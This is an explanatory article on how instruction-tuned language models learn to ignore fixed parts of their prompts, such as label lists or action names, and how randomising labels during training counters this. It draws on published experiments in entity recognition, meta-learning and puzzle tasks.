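# Shortcut learning from fixed prompt templates in instruction-tuned language models, and label randomisation as a remedy

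## Why a model can learn to ignore a fixed part of its prompt

Shortcut learning from fixed prompt templates can arise when developers train a language model to follow written instructions. If part of the prompt never changes during training, or changes only when the subject matter does, the model can get every training answer right without using that part. The fault tends to surface later, when a user edits that part and the answers stay the same. Label randomisation is a remedy applied to the training data. Developers randomly vary the names, number or order of the permitted answers from one training example to the next, hoping that memorising them will no longer help the model.

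### A prompt with a label list

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning of a language model on pairs of a written instruction and the desired answer. It starts from a model that has already learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a very large body of text. According to *Exploring and Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Generative Large Language Models* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), instruction tuning is attractive because the tuned model does well on tasks that were absent from its training.

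Much of the training material started life as ordinary annotated datasets. Developers insert each example into a template, a fixed text with gaps, and the result is a prompt. Named entity recognition, the task of finding names in a text and stating what type of thing each one names, is a convenient case. The prompt below follows the pattern that Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Boundaries*, used to train their B2NER entity-recognition models:

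> Instruction: Find all the entities in the text. Answer in the form "label: entity".
> Label Set: [person, location, organisation]
> Text: Rosa Marin flew from Oslo to Lima.
> Answer: person: Rosa Marin; location: Oslo; location: Lima

The label list, on the "Label Set" line of the prompt, names the classes or entity types the model may use. It is normally the same for every example from one dataset, because the dataset's annotators marked only those types.

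Training lowers a quantity known as the loss, and in conventional instruction tuning the loss covers only the answer. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) treats each example as an instruction I followed by a completion C of n tokens, and defines the loss as the negative log-likelihood of the completion given the instruction:

loss = −[log p(C₁ | I) + log p(C₂ | I, C₁) + … + log p(Cₙ | I, C₁, …, Cₙ₋₁)]

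The loss depends only on the answer tokens, and it is high when the model gives the correct ones a low probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends excluding prompt tokens from the loss on the ground that including them wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. A label list in the prompt can therefore influence training only by making the answer easier to predict.

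### Shortcuts and the tests that expose them

A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the training data without doing the intended task, and that fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. A text model can take a similar shortcut by recognising which dataset a sentence came from.

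Entity recognition is usually scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the model's entities that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct entities that the model found. Yang and colleagues use a strict version, which counts an entity as correct only if its label and exact boundaries both match, and pools the counts over all entities. Suppose a user shortens the list in the example to [location, organisation]. The correct answer now contains only Oslo and Lima. A model that ignores the list still returns three entities, yet it scores fairly well, with a precision of 2/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.8.

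A model that ignores the list in its prompt can still get a perfect score if the test examples come from the same datasets as the training examples and use the same lists. Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that testing on data from the training distribution cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule. This is why researchers are interested in out-of-domain testing, which uses datasets that the developers held out of training, often with labels the model has not seen. Yang and colleagues held out seven English datasets and seven Chinese ones. In two of the English datasets, on films and restaurants, every entity type was new to the model.

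### When the text already identifies the list

In what follows, a model "reads" the label list if changing the list changes its answer in the appropriate way. Write x for the text, L for the label list and y for the correct answer. The entropy H(y | x) is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the answer for someone who knows the text. No model that sees only the text can bring its average loss below H(y | x), and no model that sees both text and list can bring it below H(y | x, L). The gap between the two floors is the conditional mutual information:

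I(y; L | x) = H(y | x) − H(y | x, L)

This is the most a model can gain from reading the list during training. It cannot exceed H(L | x), the uncertainty about the list that remains given the text, because a list that the text already predicts adds no information.

Suppose a model is trained on two invented datasets. *Dispatch* consists of news reports and always carries the list [person, location, organisation]. *Kitchen* consists of recipes and always carries [ingredient, utensil]. A news sentence such as "Rosa Marin flew from Oslo to Lima" is easy to tell from a recipe sentence such as "Fry the garlic in a copper pan". The text therefore identifies the dataset, and the dataset fixes the list, so H(L | x) = 0 and hence I(y; L | x) = 0. A model that always extracts people, places and organisations from news, and ingredients and utensils from recipes, reaches exactly the same minimum loss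 as a model that uses the list every time. However, if the first model is given the recipe sentence with the list [organisation], it will still return the garlic and the pan.

The conclusion holds even when the separation is imperfect. If every text identified its dataset with 99 per cent certainty, H(L | x) would be about 0.08 bits, so reading the list could save at most that much per answer. Real collections often come close to this. Yang and colleagues assembled a collection of 54 datasets from 16 domains, including medical records, product titles and legal case descriptions. They report that models memorised the shared label lists instead of learning what the labels meant.

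*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same inequality in robotics, with a camera image in place of the text. The models it studies receive an image v and a spoken-style instruction ℓ and produce an action a. If the image nearly determines the instruction, so that H(ℓ | v) ≤ ε for some small ε, the minimum loss of a model that ignores the instruction is at most ε higher than that of a model that uses it. Xu, Zhu and colleagues measured H(ℓ | v) by training a classifier to guess the instruction from a single video frame. It was 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ on a simulated benchmark with 10 instructions and 7.2 × 10⁻² on their own dataset with 75 instructions, which they built so that objects and targets varied.

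Xu and colleagues report that three existing robot models trained on such data succeeded on 98 to 99 per cent of the original tasks, and on 90 to 98 per cent when the instruction was reworded. When the instruction named a different task in the same setting, success fell to between 0 and 1 per cent. The models would show this pattern if they ignored the instruction, but a new task also calls for movements they were trained on less, and they did almost as badly when only the positions of objects changed.

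*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison by training robot models with the instruction hidden. On three subsets of the benchmark, where each scene went with a single task, the blinded model did nearly as well as the full one: 90.2 per cent against 97.8, 99.6 against 98.8, and 86.0 against 92.0. On the fourth, where several tasks shared the same scene, it scored 9.8 per cent against 97.4. Because the blinded model had no instruction to use, its scores show only that the shortcut was available in the first three subsets and unavailable in the fourth, not that the full model took it.

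*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes such shortcuts to a training mixture with little variety within each sub-dataset and large differences between sub-datasets. *Dispatch* and *Kitchen* have both properties.

### When the list serves as a tag

Sometimes the text does not show which dataset it comes from. Suppose we replace *Kitchen* with *Bulletin*, another collection of news reports, whose label list is [person, location, organisation, geopolitical entity]. Its annotators use "location" only for natural features such as mountains and rivers, and label cities and countries "geopolitical entity". The sentence about Rosa Marin could come from either *Dispatch* or *Bulletin*, but the correct label for Oslo is "location" in *Dispatch* and "geopolitical entity" in *Bulletin*.

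If each dataset supplies half of the examples, H(y | x) for this sentence is 1 bit and H(y | x, L) is 0, so the list provides 1 bit of information about y. A model that ignores the list will therefore predict y less accurately than one that uses it. But the model only needs to know which of the two lists it has been given. Let t be any feature that distinguishes them, such as whether the list has a fourth item. Given t, the rest of the list is redundant, so I(y; L | x, t) = 0. The model can use the list as a tag that identifies the dataset, then reproduce the annotation habits it has memorised for that dataset.

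This shortcut is harder to detect than plain neglect because the answers do change with the list. When the list is new, they change in the wrong way. Given [person, river, company, vehicle], a model that counts items will mistake the prompt for the one used with *Bulletin* and may label Oslo as a geopolitical entity, a type the user never requested. On the training data, treating the list as a tag always gives the same answers as reading it. For example, the words "geopolitical entity" would also tell an attentive reader that cities don't belong under "location".

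The conflict between *Dispatch* and *Bulletin* is closely modelled on one between two standard datasets, CoNLL and OntoNotes. CoNLL puts countries and states under the label LOC, while OntoNotes gives them a separate label. Yang and colleagues trained a small recogniser on each dataset and tested it on the other for LOC. The recogniser trained on CoNLL scored an F1 of 8.66 on OntoNotes, with a precision of only 4.64. The one trained on OntoNotes scored an F1 of 2.35 on CoNLL, with a recall of 1.20. Training on both datasets therefore strongly rewards a model for identifying which one an example comes from.

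The same researchers tried giving the model that information directly, by putting dataset names in the prompt. Their full method, which includes standardised label definitions across datasets, reached an average out-of-domain F1 of 65.1. The score was 60.5 without the standardisation and 58.8 with dataset names in place of the standardised definitions. The explicit tag therefore slightly lowered performance on datasets the model had not seen in training, where a learned tag is of no use. The researchers also show a baseline model that was given a list of entity types for a Chinese address dataset but answered with types outside that list, in the style of other datasets it was trained on. This is a single case chosen as an illustration, but it is what the tag shortcut would produce.

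Sun and colleagues describe a wider family of such associations. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning on one task can link a superficial feature of the text to a label, while instruction tuning can link the task, the feature and the label together. They tested this on pairs of sentences that share many words, where a model may infer that one sentence follows from the other merely because the words overlap. T5-XXL showed no loss of accuracy on the pairs where that inference is wrong, but its instruction-tuned version, Flan-T5-XXL, was 54.8 percentage points less accurate on those pairs than on the rest. The cue in this test was word overlap, not a label list, so the result is relevant to label lists only because it suggests that instruction tuning can itself introduce shortcuts that the untuned model lacked.

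### What random changes can and cannot do

A random change to the prompt is an answer-preserving randomisation if the correct answer stays the same, and an answer-changing randomisation if it changes. The information argument has different consequences for the two cases. The table applies four measures to the running example.

| Measure | Label list in the prompt | Correct answer | Bits about the answer that the text leaves open |
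|---|---|---|---|
| None | person, location, organisation | person: Rosa Marin; location: Oslo; location: Lima | 0 |
| Label shuffling: a new random order each time | organisation, person, location | as above | 0 |
| Dynamic label set: number and order vary, but every label in the answer stays | location, person | as above | 0 |
| Label dropout: random labels disappear from prompt and answer | organisation, location | location: Oslo; location: Lima | 2 |
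| Name masking: placeholders replace the names in prompt and answer | LABEL_1 (places), LABEL_2 (people), LABEL_3 (organisations) | LABEL_2: Rosa Marin; LABEL_1: Oslo; LABEL_1: Lima | 2.6 |

The last column applies when the text identifies the dataset, as with *Dispatch* and *Kitchen*. Shuffling the list changes neither x nor y, so H(y | x) stays at zero, and a model that ignores the list can still reach the minimum loss.

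Shuffling the labels has only a limited effect against the tag. It removes cues that depend on order, such as which label comes first, but the set of names stays the same. A dynamic label set also removes the length of the list as a cue. In the *Bulletin* version of the Oslo sentence, however, "geopolitical entity" always stays on the list because the answer contains it, so the giveaway remains in the very case where it matters. The measure can at least push the model from recognising a whole list towards attending to individual names, which is closer to the intended behaviour.

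The dynamic label set never removes a label that the answer needs, so a label missing from the list cannot appear in the answer. A model unsure whether "Jordan" is a person or a country can therefore decide if only one of the two types is listed. This gives the model some incentive to read the list, but the benefit cannot exceed the uncertainty that remains given the text, H(y | x), which is close to zero on easy examples.

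Answer-changing measures raise H(y | x). Suppose label dropout keeps each label with probability one half. The sentence about Rosa Marin then has four equally likely correct answers (both types, people only, places only, nothing), which makes 2 bits of uncertainty that the list fully resolves. A model that ignores the list must incur an average loss of at least 2 bits on this sentence, however well it knows the dataset. Dropping "organisation" adds no uncertainty because the sentence mentions none, so dropout encourages the model to use the list only when it applies to labels that the example contains. With name masking, the three placeholders can be assigned to the three types in six ways, each of which gives a different answer, so the uncertainty is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits.

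Randomising labels helps only if the model can work out from the prompt what each label means. If the prompt listed LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and LABEL_3 without the descriptions in brackets, the lowest achievable loss would rise equally for a model that reads the list and one that ignores it, so randomisation would only add noise to training. A model can also learn to use the list without learning to interpret new labels. When labels are randomly dropped from a fixed set, the model only has to check whether the word "person" is on the list before it reports people. Masking the label names and providing descriptions requires more, because the model has to match each description to the entities it fits.

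### The precedent in meta-learning

The idea of reassigning labels at random predates instruction tuning and comes from meta-learning, in which an algorithm trains on many small tasks so that it can later learn a new one from a few examples. Each task has a support set of a few labelled examples and a query to classify. The support set corresponds to the label list, and the query corresponds to the text. If the query alone is enough to determine the answer, the algorithm can ignore the support set, in which case it doesn't learn how to learn new tasks from examples.

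Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) named this the memorization problem in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*. They define its complete form as I(ŷ*; D | x*, θ) = 0, where ŷ* is the prediction for the query x*, D is the task's training data and θ is the learned parameters. They observe that benchmarks had usually been protected from it by their design, because researchers randomly assigned the classes to the numbers 1 to N for every task. A picture of a dog might be class 3 in one task and class 5 in the next, so no single model could solve all tasks from the query alone. Yin and colleagues call such tasks mutually exclusive.

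They then removed the protection by giving each character in Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, a fixed number. They trained the standard algorithm MAML to distinguish 20 characters using one example of each. Its accuracy on new characters was 7.8 per cent, where guessing gives 5. On the training tasks, accuracy was high even before MAML processed the support set, a direct sign that it was not using the set. Penalising the information stored in the model's weights raised accuracy on new characters to 83.3 per cent.

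Another experiment by Yin and colleagues resembles the case of the tag. They tested two algorithms that could both fit a sine wave from a few points. When they added a code for the wave's amplitude, which identifies the task, to the input, both algorithms stopped adapting to the points and generalised poorly. On a separate task of estimating an object's orientation, models that memorised had a lower training error than models that used the task data, so a falling training loss doesn't show that a model is using the data. Yin and colleagues suggest that the problem may extend to other kinds of conditional prediction, and answering a prompt that contains a label list is one of these.

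The distinction between answer-preserving and answer-changing randomisation has its formal model in Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*. They call a random alteration of the data CE-preserving if it leaves the conditional entropy H(Y | X) as it was and CE-increasing if it raises it. Rotating an image preserves it, because a rotated dog is still a dog. Permuting the class numbers increases it. Their theorem gives the amount. Let ε be random noise independent of the data, let Y′ be the altered label, and suppose that ε, x and y can always be worked out from x and y′. Then

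H(Y′ | X) = H(Y | X) + H(ε)

Because the mapping is one-to-one and the noise is independent, p(x, y′) = p(ε) p(x, y), so H(X, Y′) = H(X, Y) + H(ε). Subtracting H(X) from both sides proves the result. Rajendran and colleagues liken ε to an encryption key, because the same key scrambles the labels of both the support set and the query, and the model must recover it from the support set before it can answer. In name masking, the model recovers the key from the descriptions on the label list. Label dropout meets the one-to-one condition only for labels that occur in the example, which is why removing "organisation" added no bits above.

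Their experiments separate the effect of shuffling from that of greater variety. On Mini-ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs, with five classes and one example of each, MAML's accuracy was 30.2 per cent when the groups of classes and the order within them were fixed. Shuffling the order within the same groups raised it to 42.7 per cent, and mixing the groups as well raised it to 46.0, so most of the gain came from shuffling. Two other methods, which compare a query with its nearest examples and cannot be affected by class order, gained nothing from shuffling and about five or six points from mixed groups.

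"Shuffling" means different things in meta-learning and in prompts. In meta-learning, the order of the classes determines which label each class gets, so shuffling them changes the correct answer. Shuffling the labels in a prompt changes only the order in which their names appear, and the correct answer stays the same. The meta-learning results therefore support renaming and dropout, but not reordering.

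### How far the argument reaches

The argument so far concerns the lowest loss a model could reach, not the rule that training finds. When I(y; L | x) = 0, a model that reads the list and one that ignores it can reach the same loss, so the loss favours neither. *APT* (2026), a study of robot models, adds that the policy that ignores the instruction is simpler, and that training from a randomly initialised action module tends towards it. Instruction tuning of a language model has no newly initialised part, so this reasoning applies less strongly there.

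A shortcut allows a model to ignore the support set but does not guarantee that it will. When Rajendran and colleagues fixed the class numbers on Omniglot, their MAML models still reached 98.1 per cent accuracy, against 98.7 with full randomisation. They used 5 classes, compared with 20 for Yin and colleagues, and stopped training early; they attribute the result to sufficient training data. On Mini-ImageNet, two runs that differed only in the random seed both failed, one by ignoring the support set and the other by using it in a way that did not transfer.

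Randomisation also has drawbacks. For the orientation task, Rajendran and colleagues first added continuous random noise to the targets, and MAML then failed to fit even the training data. Restricting the noise to four fixed values fixed this. *Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation* (2020) objects that adding the same noise to support and query labels creates no tasks with additional information. Similarly, in entity recognition, showing a model "person" under a hundred names teaches it to consult the list of labels but doesn't teach it what an enzyme is.

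*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) argues that computing the loss only on the answer may leave a model struggling with unfamiliar prompts, and proposes a weighted loss on both prompt and answer. This probably wouldn't stop a model from ignoring a fixed label list. The model would learn to predict the list, which is easy when the list never varies, but it could still ignore the list when choosing its answer.

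The argument differs from practice mainly in leaving out pre-training. A language model already has some ability to act on the contents of a prompt before instruction tuning begins. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) studies that ability by training on answers alone, without the instructions, so that the tuning cannot teach any link between the two. Training with redundant label lists neither rewards the ability nor directly penalises it. The ability may survive fine-tuning, or it may fade as the model comes to rely on patterns that work on its datasets. Experiments with a frozen prompt, an instruction that stays the same in every training example, can show which happens.

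## How to test whether a model reads its prompt

The obvious test is to change the part of the prompt that stayed fixed in training and see whether the answers change to match. A good result is easy to interpret, but after a bad one, the model may have ignored the change, misunderstood it, or performed poorly because the prompt was unfamiliar. Three further measurements help distinguish these causes without access to the model's internals.

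### Four tests

Suppose a developer has trained a model on *Dispatch*, where the label list was always [person, location, organisation]. A tester renames the labels "red", "blue" and "green", explains in the prompt what each colour stands for, and gives the model the sentence about Rosa Marin's flight from Oslo to Lima.

The new-meaning score measures whether the output is correct under the changed prompt, where the correct answer is "red: Rosa Marin; blue: Oslo; blue: Lima". A model can hardly get this right without using the new list, because nothing in its training connects Oslo with blue.

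For the old-meaning score, the tester marks the same output against the answer that was correct in training, "person: Rosa Marin; location: Oslo; location: Lima". If this score is high, the model can still do the task and is doing it as though the prompt had not changed. If the tester only drops "person" from the list, Oslo and Lima are correct under both the old and new answer keys, so a model that ignores the list still scores fairly well under the new one. It is therefore better to count only the entities on which the keys differ, in this case Rosa Marin. In a game with many moves, the tester has to run the game again under the old rules rather than re-mark the transcript, because once the game rejects the first move, everything after it changes.

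The vocabulary count is the share of outputs that use only the permitted labels, whether or not the answer is right. A model that uses colours as labels but assigns them to the wrong entities has picked up the new names without their meanings. A model that guesses at random from the list scores 100%, and so does any model whose decoding software blocks every other label.

Finally, the tester can replace the instruction with scrambled or irrelevant text and compare the score with the one for the intact instruction. If the score stays about the same, the model did not need the instruction for those examples. This is expected when the input text already identifies the task, and the model might still respond to a meaningful change in the instruction. If the score falls, the instruction had some effect, but the score would also fall for a model that used the instruction only to identify the dataset.

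The first three measurements are most informative in combination.

| New-meaning score | Old-meaning score | Vocabulary count | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | High | The model reads the changed part |
| Low | High | Low | The model ignores the changed part and performs the old task |
| Low | Low | High | The model picks up the new names but misapplies them, or finds the new task too hard |
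| Low | Low | Low | The model mistakes the prompt for another one it knows, or no longer does the task properly |

To blame fine-tuning for a failure, the tester also needs results for the model before fine-tuning, and this comparison can mislead if the limit on answer length is too short. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested models on school mathematics problems. With a limit of 192 tokens per answer, an untuned Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters scored 1.0 per cent and its fine-tuned version scored 14.0 per cent. With a limit of 768 tokens, the untuned model scored 24.0 per cent and the fine-tuned version 14.5 per cent, which showed that fine-tuning had lowered performance. The shorter limit had hidden this because the untuned model reasons at length before it answers and was cut off.

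A tester can also compare a model's performance on labels that appeared in training with its performance on labels that did not, as the GoLLIE paper does for entity recognition. But new labels often come with new kinds of text, so the difficulty of the task may change too.

### From "SFT memorizes" to the frozen prompt

The fullest application of these tests began as a reply to *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). They compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates its own answers and a reward strengthens the successful ones. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B under one set of rules and tested it under another, stating the rules in the prompt each time. In GeneralPoints, a card game, the model must combine the numbers on four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training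 and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In V-IRL, a street-navigation task, the commands were compass directions in training and turns such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test.

On the text versions of both tasks, supervised fine-tuning made the model worse under the unseen rules. Its score fell from 11.5 to 3.4 per cent in the card game and from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent in navigation. Reinforcement learning raised the same starting scores to 15.0 and 91.8 per cent. Chu and colleagues concluded that supervised fine-tuning tends to memorise its training data.

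These scores cover only the new meanings, so a navigation score of 1.3 per cent could mean either that the model still answered "north" when asked for "left" or that it had forgotten how to navigate. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a version of the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares.

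The Sokoban training set had 3,981 examples, each pairing a position with the correct next move. All came from six-by-six grids with one box, and the moves were always called "up", "down", "left" and "right". In the tests, the prompt renamed the moves as the digits 1 to 4, the letters A to D, or a mix of symbols (\*, &, 1 and M). The model had 30 steps to solve each puzzle.

Lin and colleagues call their vocabulary count "validity". In Sokoban, a response is valid if the prompt allows its move. Validity started high and fell rapidly during training, while success on renamed puzzles typically rose briefly and then fell to nearly zero. Pre-training had given both models some ability to act on the prompt, so they could use the new names at first, but in this experiment they lost that ability as they trained on a frozen prompt.

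To obtain an old-meaning score, the researchers built what they call fake environments. The prompt asks for digits, but the game accepts only the original four words, so a model can succeed only by ignoring the prompt. The table gives the share of puzzles solved. The ranges cover the three sets of new names and three kinds of harder puzzle, with a larger grid, a second box, or both.

| Model and training | Original action words | Renamed actions | Renamed, but only old words accepted | Harder puzzles |
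|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, answers only | 0.98 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.19–0.64 |
| Qwen, random action words | 0.91 | 0.84–0.92 | 0 | 0.09–0.53 |
| Qwen, chain of thought | 1.00 | 0.22–0.80 | 0.03 | 0.28–0.57 |
| Qwen, random words and chain of thought | 1.00 | 0.97–1.00 | 0 | 0.40–0.74 |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 0.90 | 0.55–0.76 | 0 | 0.10–0.36 |
| Llama, answers only | 0.92 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.08–0.53 |
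| Llama, random action words | 0.91 | 0.85–0.91 | 0 | 0.12–0.47 |
| Llama, chain of thought | 0.99 | 0.21–0.43 | 0.32 | 0.24–0.60 |
| Llama, random words and chain of thought | 0.99 | 0.95–0.99 | 0 | 0.30–0.67 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.10–0.28 | 0 | 0.02–0.18 |

The "answers only" rows clearly show a model ignoring its prompt. Qwen solved none of the renamed puzzles under the new meaning. It could still play, since it solved 93 per cent of the puzzles in the fake environment, using words that the prompt no longer allowed.

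### Random action words as a remedy

For the "random action words" rows, Lin and colleagues drew four words at random from a word list for each training example. The prompt stated which word meant which direction, and the correct answer used those words. This randomisation changes the correct answer, so a model that ignores the prompt now has an average loss of at least log₂ N bits per move for a list of N words, or about 10 bits for 1,000 words.

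After the change, Qwen's score rose from 0 to between 0.84 and 0.92 on renamed puzzles and fell from 0.93 to 0 in the fake environment. Llama's scores moved in the same way. The test names were digits, letters and symbols, whereas the training names were words, so the models had learned more than a longer list of synonyms. Qwen's score with the original action words fell slightly, from 0.98 to 0.91. Neither model improved on harder puzzles, and five of the six scores on them fell.

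Chain-of-thought training, which teaches the model to include written reasoning in its answers, helped with harder puzzles. It raised scores on puzzles with two boxes from 0.35 to 0.57 for Qwen and from 0.30 to 0.58 for Llama. Both models remained unreliable when the actions had new names, and even after this training Llama solved 32 per cent of puzzles in the fake environment. Combining random words with chain of thought gave the best results on both renamed and harder puzzles.

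Lin and colleagues present the combination as a purely supervised alternative to reinforcement learning. But the written reasoning came from Qwen3-8B, which they had first trained by reinforcement learning on each task. They sampled 16 solutions per problem and kept only the correct ones. The reinforcement-learning models began with ten steps of chain-of-thought training, so the plain chain-of-thought rows are a fairer comparison than the answers-only rows. Reinforcement learning was more reliable than plain chain-of-thought training for Qwen on two of the three sets of new names. Llama did badly after reinforcement learning even with the original words, so its low scores on renamed puzzles are weak evidence about whether it read the prompt.

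### Card values, where the diagnosis is less clear

The card game, which Lin and colleagues call General Points, is a second test of the same idea. The fixed part of the prompt was the rule that jacks, queens and kings all count as 10, and the training set had 10,000 examples. For the "varied values" rows, they trained on several rules, including one where all face cards count as 8, one where they all count as 9, and one where the jack, queen and king count as 7, 8 and 9 respectively.

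| Model and training | Face cards worth 10 | Worth 5 or 7 | Worth 12, or 11 to 13 | New value stated, old one scored | A number from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, answers only | 0.61 | 0.23–0.25 | 0.06–0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Qwen, varied values | 0.78 | 0.70–0.71 | 0.07–0.09 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Qwen, chain of thought | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85–0.86 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
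| Qwen, varied values and chain of thought | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.89–0.90 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 0.93 | 0.80–0.87 | 0.80–0.82 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Llama, answers only | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Llama, varied values | 0.82 | 0.64–0.72 | 0.06–0.10 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Llama, chain of thought | 0.96 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.83–0.86 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Llama, varied values and chain of thought | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.89–0.90 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
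| Llama, reinforcement learning | 0.92 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.72–0.76 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.37 |

Llama scored 0.71 under the training rule, 0 under new rules and 0.68 when the scorer kept the old card value, which is almost exactly the Sokoban pattern. Qwen, trained on answers alone, scored 0.23 to 0.25 when face cards were worth 5 or 7 and only 0.01 when the scorer kept the old value, so it was evidently using the new rule to some extent. Only Qwen kept a moderate level of validity, which in this game means applying the stated card values and giving a legal formula. The frozen prompt therefore explains Llama's failure here much better than Qwen's.

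Under the training rule no card is worth more than 10, so testing with face cards worth 11 to 13 both changes the rule and introduces unfamiliar numbers. Models trained on varied values could handle face cards worth 5 or 7 but scored at most 0.10 on the higher values. Chu and colleagues used 11, 12 and 13 in their card test, so part of the drop they measured may have come from the arithmetic rather than the change of rule. Their navigation test does not have this problem.

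Lin and colleagues also tried to preserve the models' earlier abilities without changing the prompts, by penalising the squared distance between the new weights and the original ones. With a light penalty, Qwen still scored 0.99 on Sokoban with the original words, and its old-meaning score fell from 0.98 to 0.01. But it solved only 12 to 67 per cent of renamed puzzles, so the penalty did not fully restore its ability to use new names. Heavier penalties made both Qwen and Llama worse at the original task. A second penalty, on the divergence between the new and original models' output probabilities, is hard to assess because two rows of its Sokoban results are identical for Qwen and Llama across all eight measures, which looks like a copying error.

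The study covers two tasks and two base models of similar size. It chose which training checkpoint to report by averaging the test scores in the tables, leaving out only the fake environment. This probably inflates every method's scores, but it can't explain the contrast in Sokoban, because the answers-only models were selected the same way and still scored 0. In the card game, the varied training rules included a jack worth 7, and one of the tests makes every face card worth 7. This overlap may have raised scores on that test a little. Llama scored 0.72 on it and 0.64 with face cards worth 5, while Qwen's two scores were almost equal.

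### What models learn when there are many tasks

A single frozen prompt is an extreme case. Instruction-tuning collections contain hundreds of tasks, each with its own instruction, so the prompts vary widely even if each task's instruction stays fixed. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, examined what models gain from such a collection. They trained a 770-million-parameter version of T5 on 756 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and tested it on 119 others.

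Their main experiment changed the instructions in both training and testing. The simplified task definitions listed only the possible labels for classification tasks and were empty for free-text tasks. Models with simplified definitions did almost as well as models with the originals, whether they trained on 10 or 800 examples per task. Replacing the worked example in each training prompt with one that had the right format but the wrong answer also made little difference with up to 50 training examples per task. With 200 or more, correct worked examples gave slightly better results.

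Kung and Peng then asked where the benefit of tuning came from. After training on only one example per task, the share of outputs that used a permitted label on unseen classification tasks rose from 27 to 97 per cent, and accuracy rose from 12.78 to 43 per cent. A baseline that picked a permitted label at random scored 42.6 per cent, so almost all of this gain in accuracy could have come from learning to answer with one of the labels. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52 per cent, so the models had also learned something beyond the format.

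This result is more encouraging about label lists than its reputation suggests. The simplified definitions removed nearly everything except the label list, and the tuned models produced permitted labels on tasks they had never seen, which they could not have done by memorising the lists from training. They may have copied the labels from the two worked examples that were also in the prompt. Still, a training mixture in which the labels differ from task to task rewards a model, at least somewhat, for reading them from the prompt, which neither *Dispatch* nor a frozen Sokoban prompt does.

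Kung and Peng repeated the comparison on LLaMA-7B. Training and testing it with simplified definitions lowered its scores by 2.6 points on classification and 3.1 on free-text tasks. They also tested Alpaca, a version of LLaMA already tuned on varied instructions, without further training. Simplified definitions lowered its scores by 3.4 points on classification and 9.6 on free text. Alpaca evidently used task descriptions where the labels alone could not show what to do. Kung and Peng did not test models above 7 billion parameters.

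### Scrambled and irrelevant instructions

More recent experiments with damaged instructions gave similar results on larger models. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) trained Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on about 123,000 instructions. They varied the share of damaged instructions, up to all of them, by deleting, replacing, inserting, misspelling or reordering words. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 78.6 per cent after training on damaged instructions and 78.1 per cent after training on intact ones.

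In another experiment on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the researchers shuffled all the words in every training instruction. The model scored 62.3 per cent on a set of reasoning tasks and 58.0 per cent on school mathematics, compared with 60.9 and 56.0 per cent when trained on intact instructions. These gaps are no larger than the reported variation between runs. The researchers suggest that heavy noise may discourage a model from overfitting to fixed prompt templates.

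But these benchmarks were unlikely to reveal a loss of instruction-following, because their prompts contain several worked examples that show the model what to do. Tuning also made little difference to some of the scores. The smaller Llama scored 65.8 per cent on MMLU both before tuning and after tuning on intact instructions. The results show that these tasks don't depend on well-formed training instructions, but they don't show that a model trained on scrambled instructions would follow a new list of labels. Alajrami and colleagues also give cases where the exact words matter. In one, the model was asked which sentence had the "correct" adjective order, and it gave the wrong answer when "correct" was replaced with "following".

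Dukić, Glavaš and Šnajder (2025), in *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling*, ran the scrambling test on entity recognition and three related tasks. They trained models without any instruction, then added one of three texts at test time: the usual instruction, the same instruction with its tokens in random order, or an unrelated passage. Adding the instruction clearly hurt models whose prompts had no worked examples. It did less harm to models trained with worked examples, and the harm shrank as the number of examples grew. Dukić and colleagues conclude that instructions are largely unnecessary for good performance on these tasks.

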